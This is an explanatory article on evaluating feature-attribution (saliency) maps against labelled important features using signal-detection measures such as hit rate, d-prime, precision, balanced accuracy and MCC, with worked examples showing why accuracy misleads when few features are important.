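# Scoring feature-importance explanations with signal detection metrics when few features are important

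## Attribution maps, important features and the language of signal detection

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine learning model. A trained classifier outputs a label or a probability, which doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. An attribution method takes the model and one input and returns a number for every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a time step. The list of these numbers is called an attribution map, though many papers call it a saliency map or a heat map. Some methods compute how sharply the output changes when each feature changes a little. Others hide parts of the input and record how far the output drops, or fit a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. These differences are important when choosing a method, but they hardly matter for scoring a map, because the scoring starts from the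 finished list.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a clean example in *XAI-TRIS*. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, so the attribution map for one image is a list of 4,096 scores. In one version of the task, each image has a single tetromino (a figure made of four equal squares) somewhere on a noisy background, and the classifier has to tell T shapes from L shapes. Each square is 4 by 4 pixels, so the figure covers 64 pixels, plus a thin rim where its edge is blurred into the background. Those pixels are the important set because nothing else in the image depends on the class.

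In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did something similar for text. They took sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books, rewrote each one in a female, a male and a non-binary version, and trained a language model to tell the versions apart. One sentence is "She touches the heart of her Aunt", and its attribution map has seven numbers, one per word. The male version changes only "She", "her" and "Aunt", to "He", "his" and "Uncle", so those three words form the important set.

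In both examples, every feature has a score from the attribution method and a label from the people who built the data. Evaluating a medical test requires the same two things for each patient, the test's reading and whether the patient is actually ill. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attribution on artificial time series, explicitly treats the attributions as a detector's scores and the mask of true locations as the labels.

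The label is deliberately much coarser than the map. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) label each feature only as important or unimportant, then use measures from signal detection theory to compare the map's continuous scores with these binary labels. Ideally, one would compare the map with a correct map that held the right score for every feature, but they set this aside because the correct map is so hard to define. It would require deciding, for example, whether one pixel of a tetromino deserves twice the score of its neighbour.

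Evaluating a map this way tests where its high scores fall, not whether the classifier used those features. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, give the example of a photograph of a cat and a litter box, where the class to predict is "cat". A good detector puts high scores on the cat and low scores on the box. But the classifier may have relied on the box, and an attribution method applied afterwards can highlight the cat anyway. That map would score perfectly as a detector but mislead anyone who read it as an explanation of the model.

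### Four outcomes at a threshold

To count right and wrong answers, someone has to cut the list of scores at a threshold and treat every feature at or above it as flagged. An important feature above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. An unimportant feature above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. With invented scores for the seven words, and a threshold of 0.15, the outcomes are these:

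| Word | Score | Important? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.45 | yes | hit |
| touches | 0.05 | no | correct rejection |
| the | 0.02 | no | correct rejection |
| heart | 0.20 | no | false alarm |
| of | 0.03 | no | correct rejection |
| her | 0.12 | yes | miss |
| Aunt | 0.13 | yes | miss |

The hit rate is the share of important features that reach the threshold, here one in three. The false alarm rate is the share of unimportant features that reach it, here one in four. Precision is the share of flagged features that are important, here one in two. Prevalence is the share of all features that are important, here three in seven, and does not depend on the map or the threshold. If the evaluator lowers the threshold to 0.10, the hit rate rises to 100% and precision to 75%, while the false alarm rate stays at 25%.

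Judging a detector requires both its hit rate and its false alarm rate. An evaluator can get a hit rate of 100% from any map by flagging every word, or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging none.

Different fields use different names for these quantities. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how well AI models check claims about location, notes that the hit rate is also called the true-positive rate or recall, and that the false alarm rate is also called the false-positive rate. Medical researchers call the hit rate sensitivity and one minus the false alarm rate specificity. Lobet and Chiaromonte use a "true detection rate", which measures how much relevant signal a map captures, and a "true abstraction rate", which measures how much irrelevant signal it filters out. These are analogous to the hit rate and specificity.

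A miss is often a lesser fault than a false alarm. A classifier might determine the gender of the example sentence from "She" alone. A map that puts all its weight on "She" would then describe that classifier correctly, but the other two words would still count as misses. *GECOBench*, by Wilming and colleagues, treats such a map as no less correct than one that covers all three words. A high score on "heart" cannot be justified in this way, because that word stays the same whichever gender the sentence has.

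Prevalence varies widely between studies. In the example sentence it is 43%. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted patterns that took up 30 or 60 of the 150 steps in a series, which is 20% or 40%. The small tetromino covers about 1.6% of its picture before blurring. Prevalence is similarly low in real inspection images. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, scored maps against outlined defects in photographs of industrial products. Random maps put an average of 1.9% of their attribution inside the outlines in one collection and 2.9% in another, which is roughly the share of the image that the defects cover. They also scored maps of whole microscope slides, each with 1 to 5.5 billion pixels, against tumour regions that annotators had marked.

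### Two overlapping curves

The theory behind these terms began with radar, where an operator must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, traces the analysis of hits against false alarms to the evaluation of electronic sensors during the Second World War. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, credits the theory itself to radar researchers of the early 1950s. The psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets soon adapted it to human observers. The classic textbook is David Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966); psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli.

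In this model, each trial yields a single quantity of evidence. The evidence varies from trial to trial and is higher on average when a signal is present, but the ranges with and without a signal overlap. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Beam illustrates this with height as the only clue to whether a person is a man or a woman. Men average 178.4 cm and women 164.7 cm, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 7.1 cm. If both heights follow normal curves, a threshold of 171 cm correctly classifies about 83% of the men and misclassifies about 19% of the women as men. A higher threshold would misclassify fewer women but more men. No threshold avoids both errors, because some women are taller than some men.

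For an attribution map, the trials are the features and the evidence is the score. Unimportant features form the lower curve and important features, if the map is any good, form the higher one. The separation d-prime (written d′) is the distance between the two averages, in units of the standard deviation that the curves share. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages, in the same units. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual estimates for curves of equal width:

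$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2. A positive c means the threshold is strict, and a negative c means it is lenient.

In a psychology experiment, the participant sets the criterion. Most attribution methods only return scores, and the evaluator chooses the cutoff, so d-prime describes the map while c describes the evaluator's choice. Baer and colleagues, for instance, use every distinct score in turn as the cutoff.

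### Equal separation, unequal precision

Suppose the scores of unimportant features follow a normal curve with average 0, the scores of important features follow one with average 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Then d-prime is 2. A threshold at 2 catches half the important features and lets through 2.3% of the unimportant ones. These two rates hold however many features of each kind there are. Precision depends on the mix. With π for prevalence,

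$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Take 1,000 features with a prevalence of 25%. Of the 250 important features, 125 pass the threshold, and so do about 17 of the 750 unimportant ones, which gives a precision of about 88%. Now let the prevalence be 1%. Five of the ten important features pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 990 unimportant ones, and precision falls to about 18%. The curves have not moved and neither has the threshold. Other thresholds on the same two curves show the same gap:

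| Threshold | Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 25% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 97.7% | 50% | 39% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 64% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 88% | 18% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 99.6% | 88% |

A stricter threshold can restore the lost precision, but the map then misses nearly all the important features. At a prevalence of 1%, precision reaches 88% only when the threshold is about 4, where a map detects 2.3% of the important features. If there are ten of them, it will usually detect none. To keep the hit rate at one half with 88% precision, the map would need a d-prime of about 3.2.

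Beam explains the difference using the table of outcomes. The hit rate uses only the truly positive cases and the false alarm rate only the truly negative ones, so neither depends on the balance between the two groups. Precision does depend on it, because it divides the hits by the sum of hits and false alarms, which come from different groups. A precision of 18% on tumour slides and one of 88% on short sentences could therefore come from equally good detectors, and a fair comparison of the two figures requires knowing the prevalences.

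The two normal curves are only a rough idealisation for attribution maps. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, so a thousand features are far from equivalent to a thousand independent trials. Many maps also consist mostly of zeros, so their scores are not normally distributed. The formula for d-prime breaks down when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite there, and a hit rate of 0 or 1 is not unusual with only ten important features. Psychologists handle this by replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. Benchmarks of attribution methods have mostly adopted the signal detection framework without d-prime. In their linear benchmark, Wilming and colleagues report precision at a fixed specificity and the ROC area, which summarises hits against false alarms over all thresholds and needs no assumption about the shape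 of the curves.

### Three maps of 1,000 features

A small artificial case makes it possible to check the behaviour of any score by hand. An input has 1,000 features and ten of them are important, so the prevalence is 1%. Rank 1 goes to the feature with the highest score and rank 1,000 to the one with the lowest. Three attribution methods return three maps of this same input:

| Map | The ten important features | The 990 unimportant features |
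|---|---|---|
| A | ranks 21 to 30 | ranks 1 to 20 and 31 to 1,000 |
| B | ranks 1 to 8, and ranks 504 and 505 | ranks 9 to 503 and 506 to 1,000 |
| C | five have positive scores, five have a score of exactly zero | all have a score of exactly zero |

Map A ranks all ten important features close together near the top, but below twenty unimportant ones. An image map could look like this if the method gave its highest scores to a bright patch of background and its next highest to the object. Map B ranks eight important features first and the other two in the middle of the list, where a reader would not notice them.

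The definitions of Maps A and B give only ranks because hits and false alarms depend only on the order of the features. Doubling every score, or squaring scores that are all positive, leaves the hits and false alarms unchanged as long as the threshold is transformed in the same way. Metrics that use the size of the attributions need more information than the ranks.

Map C comes from a method that returns sparse explanations. Its five positive scores all belong to important features, and the other 995 features, including five important ones, all score zero. Such ties are common in practice. The sparse regression in Danese and colleagues' method often gives many image patches the same value, usually zero, so they added a second, weaker estimate for every patch to get a complete ranking. Map C has no such estimate, so its other five important features have no rank of their own, and any position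 a program reports for them comes from the program's rule for breaking ties.

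## Preparing the labels and the ranking

For maps A, B and C, the ten important features and the ranking of all 1,000 by score were given. With a real map, the evaluator has to decide both, and some of these choices can make a good detector look bad without changing the map.

### Four sources of labels

In their linear benchmark, Wilming and colleagues distinguish two definitions of the important set. Under the first, a feature is important if it has a statistical relation to the target. Writing $X_d$ for feature d and $Y$ for the target, the set is

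$$\mathcal{F}^+_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d : X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

The crossed-out symbol means "not independent of", so knowing the feature's value changes the probability distribution of the target. The formula doesn't involve a model, so every classifier trained on the same data gets the same labels. A high score against these labels means that the map highlights features that carry information about the target, whether or not the classifier used them.

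This definition tests features one at a time, so it misses features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is whether two fair coins landed the same way up. Neither coin alone reveals anything about the answer, so the definition excludes both, although the task requires both. Wilming and colleagues concede a similar difficulty with images, where objects of every class can occupy the same pixels.

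Under the second definition, a feature is important if it influences the model's output. For a linear model, these are the features with non-zero weights. They are much harder to identify for a neural network, and Wilming and colleagues don't attempt it. A high score against these labels means the map correctly shows which features the model uses, including any it shouldn't rely on.

Planting the important features can provide labels under either definition. The tetromino pictures and the rewritten sentences have a pattern planted in the data, which determines which features are informative but not which ones a trained network will use. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, planted the rule in the model. They set by hand the weights of 14 graph neural networks (networks whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges, here atoms joined by bonds) so that each detects one chemical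 motif. Since they wrote the rule, they know which atoms it depends on. They still had to decide how to label some atoms, such as the "wildcard" in some motifs, which must be present but can be of any element. They count it as important because its presence affects the output.

The last source of labels is human annotation. Sometimes annotators mark the parts of an input that they think justify the answer. More often, researchers reuse outlines or boxes drawn for another purpose, and a box around a dog also labels the grass in its corners as important. In its catalogue of explanation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) treats such labels as a test of plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations. It uses "fidelity" only for tests on data built so that exactly one rationale leads to the answer.

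Expert knowledge can also produce labels that fail the first definition. MUTAG is a collection of molecules, some of which cause mutations, and several evaluations used its NO₂ groups as the important set. *DT+GNN* (2022), which presents a graph network built from decision trees, reports that every molecule in MUTAG contains that group. The group's presence alone therefore cannot separate the classes.

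A ranking test can't be used when an input's features are all important or all unimportant. Matuszek and colleagues therefore leave out molecules made entirely of the motif, since every atom in them is important. For molecules without the motif, which have no important atoms, they instead check whether the map is flat. They count it as a success if no atom's score is an outlier by the usual box-plot rule (more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles).

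### A feature that helps without being informative

The two definitions come apart over suppressor variables, features with no statistical relation to the target that still help a model by cancelling noise in other features. Wilming and colleagues give a case with only two features:

$$x_1 = a_1 s + d_1 r, \qquad x_2 = d_2 r, \qquad y = s$$

Here s is the signal, r is a distractor independent of it, and none of the coefficients is zero. The first feature mixes signal and distractor. The second contains only the distractor, so it gives no information about y. A linear model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which works out as

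$$w_1 a_1 s + (w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)\, r$$

For this to equal y on every input, the coefficient of s must be 1 and the coefficient of r must be 0. That requires $w_1 = 1/a_1$ and $w_2 = -d_1/(a_1 d_2)$. Because $d_1$ is nonzero, $w_2$ is also nonzero.

With $a_1 = 1$, $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, the best model is $x_1 - 2x_2$. If s is 3 and r is 5, then $x_1$ is 13 and $x_2$ is 5, and the model returns 13 − 10 = 3. When s and r have the same variance, $x_1$ alone accounts for 20% of the variance of y, $x_2$ alone accounts for none, and together they account for all of it. Ranking the features by the size of their weights puts $x_2$ first, which is a false alarm under the first definition and a hit under the second.

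In a clinical version of the example, y is a disease, s is a blood marker that tracks the disease perfectly, and r is the difference between the sexes in the marker's normal level. Sex is unrelated to the disease. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose better, so its explanation may give sex a high score.

Wilming and colleagues hold that the high score is a false positive. People read a highlighted feature as a correlate or even a cause of the target, so a clinician could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. A clinician who knows that it doesn't may instead distrust a sound model. Wilming and colleagues grant that a list of influential features can help with debugging, but they argue that influence makes little sense apart from the data, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. A method that changes one while holding the other fixed tests the model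 on inputs unlike those it was built for.

The case for crediting $x_2$ is that the model uses it. Without it, the model goes from explaining everything to explaining a fifth. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a hospital records the wrong sex needs a map that shows this dependence, and a map that gives $x_2$ zero importance would be false. Matuszek and colleagues adopt this view, which they call "true to the model". *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) accepts both views, because some users want to understand the phenomenon and others the model, and the two groups need different evaluations.

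A benchmark that includes suppressors and labels features by their statistical relation to the target will penalize a method that reports a linear model's weights exactly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many popular methods on a similar two-feature problem and finds that most give the suppressor a non-zero score. One alternative is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the numerical example, with both variances equal to 1, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

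A high score on an uninformative feature may have little to do with what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a picture dataset. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. All five attribution methods tested gave the watermarked area a raised score at test time, even when the network was trained without watermarks. Which version a network was trained on explained at most 3% of the variation in those scores. Anyone who claims that a high score reflects the model therefore needs separate evidence that the model relies on the feature.

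### Misses that may not be errors

Labelling by statistical relation gives the largest set of features that a method may reasonably highlight, but a trained model may need only some of them, as with the classifier that predicts gender from "She" alone. Map B perfectly describes a classifier that used only the eight features at the top of the map, but it misses two features if the classifier used all ten. The labels are the same in both cases. Map C could likewise be a complete account of a classifier that uses five features.

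That explanation does not apply to Map A, whose first twenty features have no relation to the target. Because false alarms are harder to excuse than missed features, Wilming and colleagues report PREC90, which measures precision under a strict threshold and penalises missed features much less than false alarms. They also suggest keeping only the statistically related features that a conventional attribution method also selects, which would leave only $x_1$ in the two-feature example.

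When all the valid explanations are known in advance, the evaluator can list them. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) compares a map with each valid explanation and keeps the best match. The match is measured by the Jaccard index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. Suppose either atoms 1 to 3 or atoms 4 to 6 would be enough to justify the answer. A map that flags atoms 1 to 3 scores 0.5 if all six atoms count as important, and 1 under the best-match rule. The rule is lenient, though, because the map would still score 1 if the model had relied on atoms 4 to 6.

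### Objections to comparing with labels at all

Despite its title, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) criticizes badly chosen labels, not the whole approach. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the pitfalls they identify. One is that a network may output one class by default and use only evidence for the other. *DT+GNN* gives the example of a network trained to tell graphs with a "house" shape from graphs with a ring. The network learned only to recognize houses and classified everything else as "not a house". Because it had learned nothing about rings, its explanations for ring graphs did not match the labelled rings.

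Redundant evidence, another pitfall on the list, is the subset problem again. Faber and colleagues also warn that a map can score well for trivial reasons, such as by highlighting whatever lies nearest to the target node. Amara and colleagues provide good evidence for this concern. The best method they tested on the common synthetic benchmarks was personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, without using the model. Gradient-based methods did better on data with more complex structure.

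As a remedy, Faber and colleagues propose better ground truth, and they built three synthetic benchmarks to provide it. They keep labels because testing importance by deleting features can fail. If a graph contains two motifs and either is enough for its class, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, so the test would wrongly rate both as unimportant. Agarwal and colleagues responded with a generator designed to avoid redundant explanations, weak predictors and trivially correct answers.

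An accurate model can still have learned the wrong rule. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on the house-or-ring task, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then computed attribution maps with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input, and measured the maps' ROC area against the planted shapes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The area was 1.0 for one convolutional network but only 0.776 for a recursive network.

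The attribution method was apparently not at fault. In this dataset, every ring graph averages 2 edges per node and every house graph averages 2.08, so a network can use edge counts instead of shapes. When Fontanesi and colleagues relabelled the nodes with more than three edges as the important ones, the score for the recursive network's maps rose to 1.0, while the convolutional network's fell from 1.0 to 0.412. This evidence is somewhat weaker because they chose the new labels after looking at the maps and because, as they note, integrated gradients may favour well-connected nodes in data like these. But a second attribution method gave nearly the same rise for the recursive network, from 0.769 to 1.0.

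The assumption that a model uses the intended features if its predictions are accurate fails here. DFKI's catalogue identifies this assumption and repeats the advice to score only predictions that are both correct and confident. Checking for correctness would not have helped here, because every prediction was correct.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object more generally that if the labels are fixed for each input, the score doesn't depend on which model is being explained. If the labels are fixed for each model, every input has the same correct answer, even though the model may behave differently on different inputs. Their example is a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, which existing benchmarks take as the true explanation. Under the usual agreement measures, an explanation gets full marks if it gives both features positive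 scores and the first score is larger. The same explanation would get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98.

Part of this objection is about coarse scoring. A measure that compared sizes would distinguish those models, which binary labels are designed not to do. The objection to fixed labels is stronger, because the feature with the smaller weight can contribute more to the output. For an input of 1 and 10, for example, the two features contribute 0.7 and 3. An evaluator can address this by computing the labels from both the model and the input, as Matuszek and colleagues do when they mark the motif's atoms in each molecule. This requires knowing the model's rule, which is unknown for most deployed networks.

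Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that needs no labels. It scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output across a dataset. On the suppressor example, it would agree with Wilming and colleagues. The best model's output is s, and $x_2$ alone cannot predict s, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first would score poorly when only the top feature counts. However, if the data contained an exact copy of $x_1$ to which the model gave no weight, AXE could not distinguish the two, because the copy would predict the output just as well.

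### Signs and channels

Once the labels are fixed, the evaluator has to turn the map into a single ordered list. Many methods return signed scores, positive for features that push towards a class and negative for features that push against it. Wilming and colleagues take absolute values first. In this invented case with five features, doing so changes the order:

| Feature | Important? | Signed score | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute value |
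|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | yes | −0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| R | no | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| S | no | −0.7 | 4 | 2 |
| T | no | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |

Ranking by absolute value instead of signed value moves Q from last place to first, but it also moves S above P. The number of important features in the top three rises from one to two.

The choice between ranking features by signed or absolute scores should depend on what the labels mark. If they mark everything that bears on the decision, absolute values are appropriate, because strong evidence against a class belongs near the top. If they mark only evidence for one class, the ranking should keep the sign. For example, in a photograph of a cat beside a dog, with only the cat's pixels labelled, a good map for "cat" may give the dog's pixels large negative scores. Taking absolute values would move those pixels near the top of the ranking,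 where they would count as false alarms instead of correct rejections.

Colour images have three scores per pixel, one for each channel, and taking absolute values before or after summing them can again change the ranking. Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and another has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Summing first gives totals of 0 and 0.4, while taking absolute values first gives 1.0 and 0.4, which ranks the first pixel higher. Clark and colleagues take absolute values and then average the channels. Averaging gives the same ranking as summing, but taking the largest of the three values may not.

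### Resolution and units

Some methods return a map coarser than the input. Class activation maps, for example, come from a late layer of an image network. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the map is often a 7 by 7 grid, which software stretches to full size, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels.

Stretching block scores over individual features limits precision when the important set is small. Suppose a method scores 1,000 features in 40 blocks of 25, and all ten important features lie in one block. The best possible map gives that block the highest score, so 25 features tie for first place and precision is 40%. If the ten features straddle two blocks, flagging both gives a precision of 20%. Smooth interpolation between blocks would break the ties, but it would order the features within a block by their distances to neighbouring blocks, and the method supplied no extra information about that order.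 The evaluator can instead coarsen the labels and call a block important if it contains any important feature. This is fairer to the method but changes the task, because prevalence rises from 1% to 2.5% when one block in 40 is important.

Graph methods raise a similar problem when they score edges but the labels are on nodes. Matuszek and colleagues give each atom the sum of its bonds' scores, reasoning that a bond inside the motif always joins two of its atoms. Summing favours well-connected nodes. A node with six edges scored 0.1 each gets 0.6 and outranks a node with a single edge scored 0.5. Using the average or maximum would reverse that order.

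### From single inputs to a global map

To get a map for the whole model, Wilming and colleagues average the absolute maps over N inputs:

$$\text{global score of feature } d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lvert \text{score of feature } d \text{ on input } n \rvert$$

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. Without this step, a feature that scores +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half would average zero. However, noise no longer cancels either. An unimportant feature whose scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute score of about 0.8, so it would outrank an important feature that always scores 0.5. Signed averaging would rank the two correctly. If all features are equally noisy, the noise raises their averages by similar amounts and distorts the ranking less.

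Scoring a global map also requires the same pixels to be important in every image. This is true in the linear benchmark, so one set of labels works for all images. If the tetromino moves between images, the average map spreads it over the whole image, and only the maps for individual images are worth scoring.

### Where ties come from

Map C has 995 features tied at zero, and several of the choices above produce similar ties. Stretching a coarse grid copies one value across a block. Clipping negative scores to zero gives the same score to every feature that counted against the class. Amara and colleagues describe "hard" masks, which set every positive score to 1 and so tie the selected features as well. Saving a map as an ordinary greyscale image leaves at most 256 distinct values, however many pixels it has.

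Other ties come from the method itself, as in Map C. For one molecule that Matuszek and colleagues show, four of the seven methods returned a null map, which gives no ranking.

Programs often break ties by the order in which the features were stored. If the five zero-scored important features of Map C came first in the file, they would take ranks 6 to 10 and the map would look perfect, but if they came last, they would take ranks 996 to 1,000. The evaluator can avoid this by passing the raw scores to a metric that handles ties explicitly, or by shuffling the tied features many times and averaging the results.

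## Why accuracy misleads when few features are important

The simplest way to score a map is to mark some features as important and calculate accuracy, the share of the 1,000 features that are correctly marked or left unmarked. For Maps A and B, suppose the evaluator marks the ten highest-ranked features, matching the size of the important set. For Map C, the evaluator marks only the five features with positive scores, because all the others are tied. We compare these maps with a blank map, in which no features are marked.

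| Map | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 990 | 99.0% |
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 98.0% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 988 | 99.6% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 990 | 99.5% |

The blank map is useless, yet it has higher accuracy than Map A and is only 0.6 percentage points below Map B. Accuracy can also stay the same when a map's marks become far more useful. If the evaluator marks the top thirty features of Map A instead of the top ten, the hits go from none to all ten important features and the false alarms go from ten to twenty, but accuracy stays at 98.0%.

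### Where the 99% comes from

With π for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

A blank map has H = 0 and F = 0, so its accuracy is always 1 − π. Subtracting this from the accuracy of any other map leaves

$$\text{accuracy} - (1-\pi) = \frac{\text{hits} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{number of features}}$$

Even a perfect map's accuracy is therefore only π higher than a blank one's, which is one percentage point in the running example. A map scores higher than the blank one only if it has more hits than false alarms, meaning its precision is over 50%. Good detectors often have lower precision than this when few features are important. At a threshold of 2, the first section's detector with a d-prime of 2 had a precision of only 18% and an accuracy of about 97%, compared with 99% for the blank map.

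Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley scored 1.6 percentage points lower because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits by 44.

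### Attribution scores have no natural cut-off

Accuracy also requires a threshold, and attribution scores don't come with one. A tornado forecast is already a yes or a no, and a classifier's probability has an obvious midpoint, but an attribution score may be a gradient, a drop in probability or a regression weight, each in its own units.

Suppose one method scores the eight leading features of Map B between 0.6 and 0.9 and all other features below 0.3. Another method returns the same map with every score divided by ten, so the two maps contain the same information. At a threshold of 0.5, the first map has eight hits, no false alarms and an accuracy of 99.8%, while the second has no marked features and an accuracy of 99.0%.

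Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, met this problem with attention weights, which some neural networks use to average over the parts of an input. Their inputs were sets of 250 items, and the weights in each set summed to 1, so the average weight was 0.004 and at most one item could exceed 0.5. They warn against treating such weights as probabilities and advise caution with any metric that needs a cut-off, including accuracy. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) still converts importance scores to ones and zeros at a preset threshold before comparing methods.

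Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread. A single outlier can push all the other features below the threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, rescaled the maps of seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions and measured their overlap with the outlined lesion at several thresholds. The measure was intersection over union, defined below. These are the four methods that scored highest at a threshold of 0.3:

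| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| GradCAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first while its own score stays the same. The constant score suggests that its rescaled maps had almost no values between 0.3 and 0.7. But Aksoy overstates the effect in the abstract, writing that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points. That figure compares one method's single-threshold scores with its average over many thresholds, and that method came last at all three thresholds here.

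Aksoy averages the overlap over 19 thresholds to avoid relying on a single one. But squaring all the scores in a map would still change the average without changing their ranking.

Researchers who use attribution maps to locate objects have had a similar problem. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) found that some newer methods produced maps that were more spread out than the original class activation maps. These methods could appear better at a fixed threshold, but the differences were much smaller when each method used its best threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) reported that the best threshold also varied widely between datasets and network architectures.

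Marking a fixed number of top-ranked features makes the units and spread of the scores irrelevant, because only the ranking counts. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) marks as many pixels as the relevant object covers, but notes that the overlap can vary a lot with the number chosen and that the marks don't show how high the pixels just below the cutoff score. In its toy example, every pixel of the relevant object scores 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8. The marked pixels cover the relevant object exactly, so the overlap is perfect, although the irrelevant object holds about a quarter of the total attribution.

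### Better scores at one threshold

Several other scores use the same four counts as accuracy but give less weight to correct rejections. Write TP for hits, FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for correct rejections, after the usual names "true positive", "false positive" and so on. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1-F)}{2}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

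$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

IoU is intersection over union, another name for the Jaccard index from the previous section, and MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient. The table below shows the maps' scores with the same marks as before. Its last two rows give d-prime and the criterion c, with rates of exactly 0 replaced as described in the first section.

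| Score | Blank | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.899 | 0.750 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MCC | undefined | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| d-prime | 1.64 | 0.68 | 3.72 | 3.29 |
| Criterion c | 2.47 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 1.64 |

Balanced accuracy gives half the weight to the important features and half to the unimportant ones, however many there are of each. A blank map therefore always scores 0.5. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed an equivalent score, H − F, in reply to Finley. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the score's modern name, Youden's index, and states that it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

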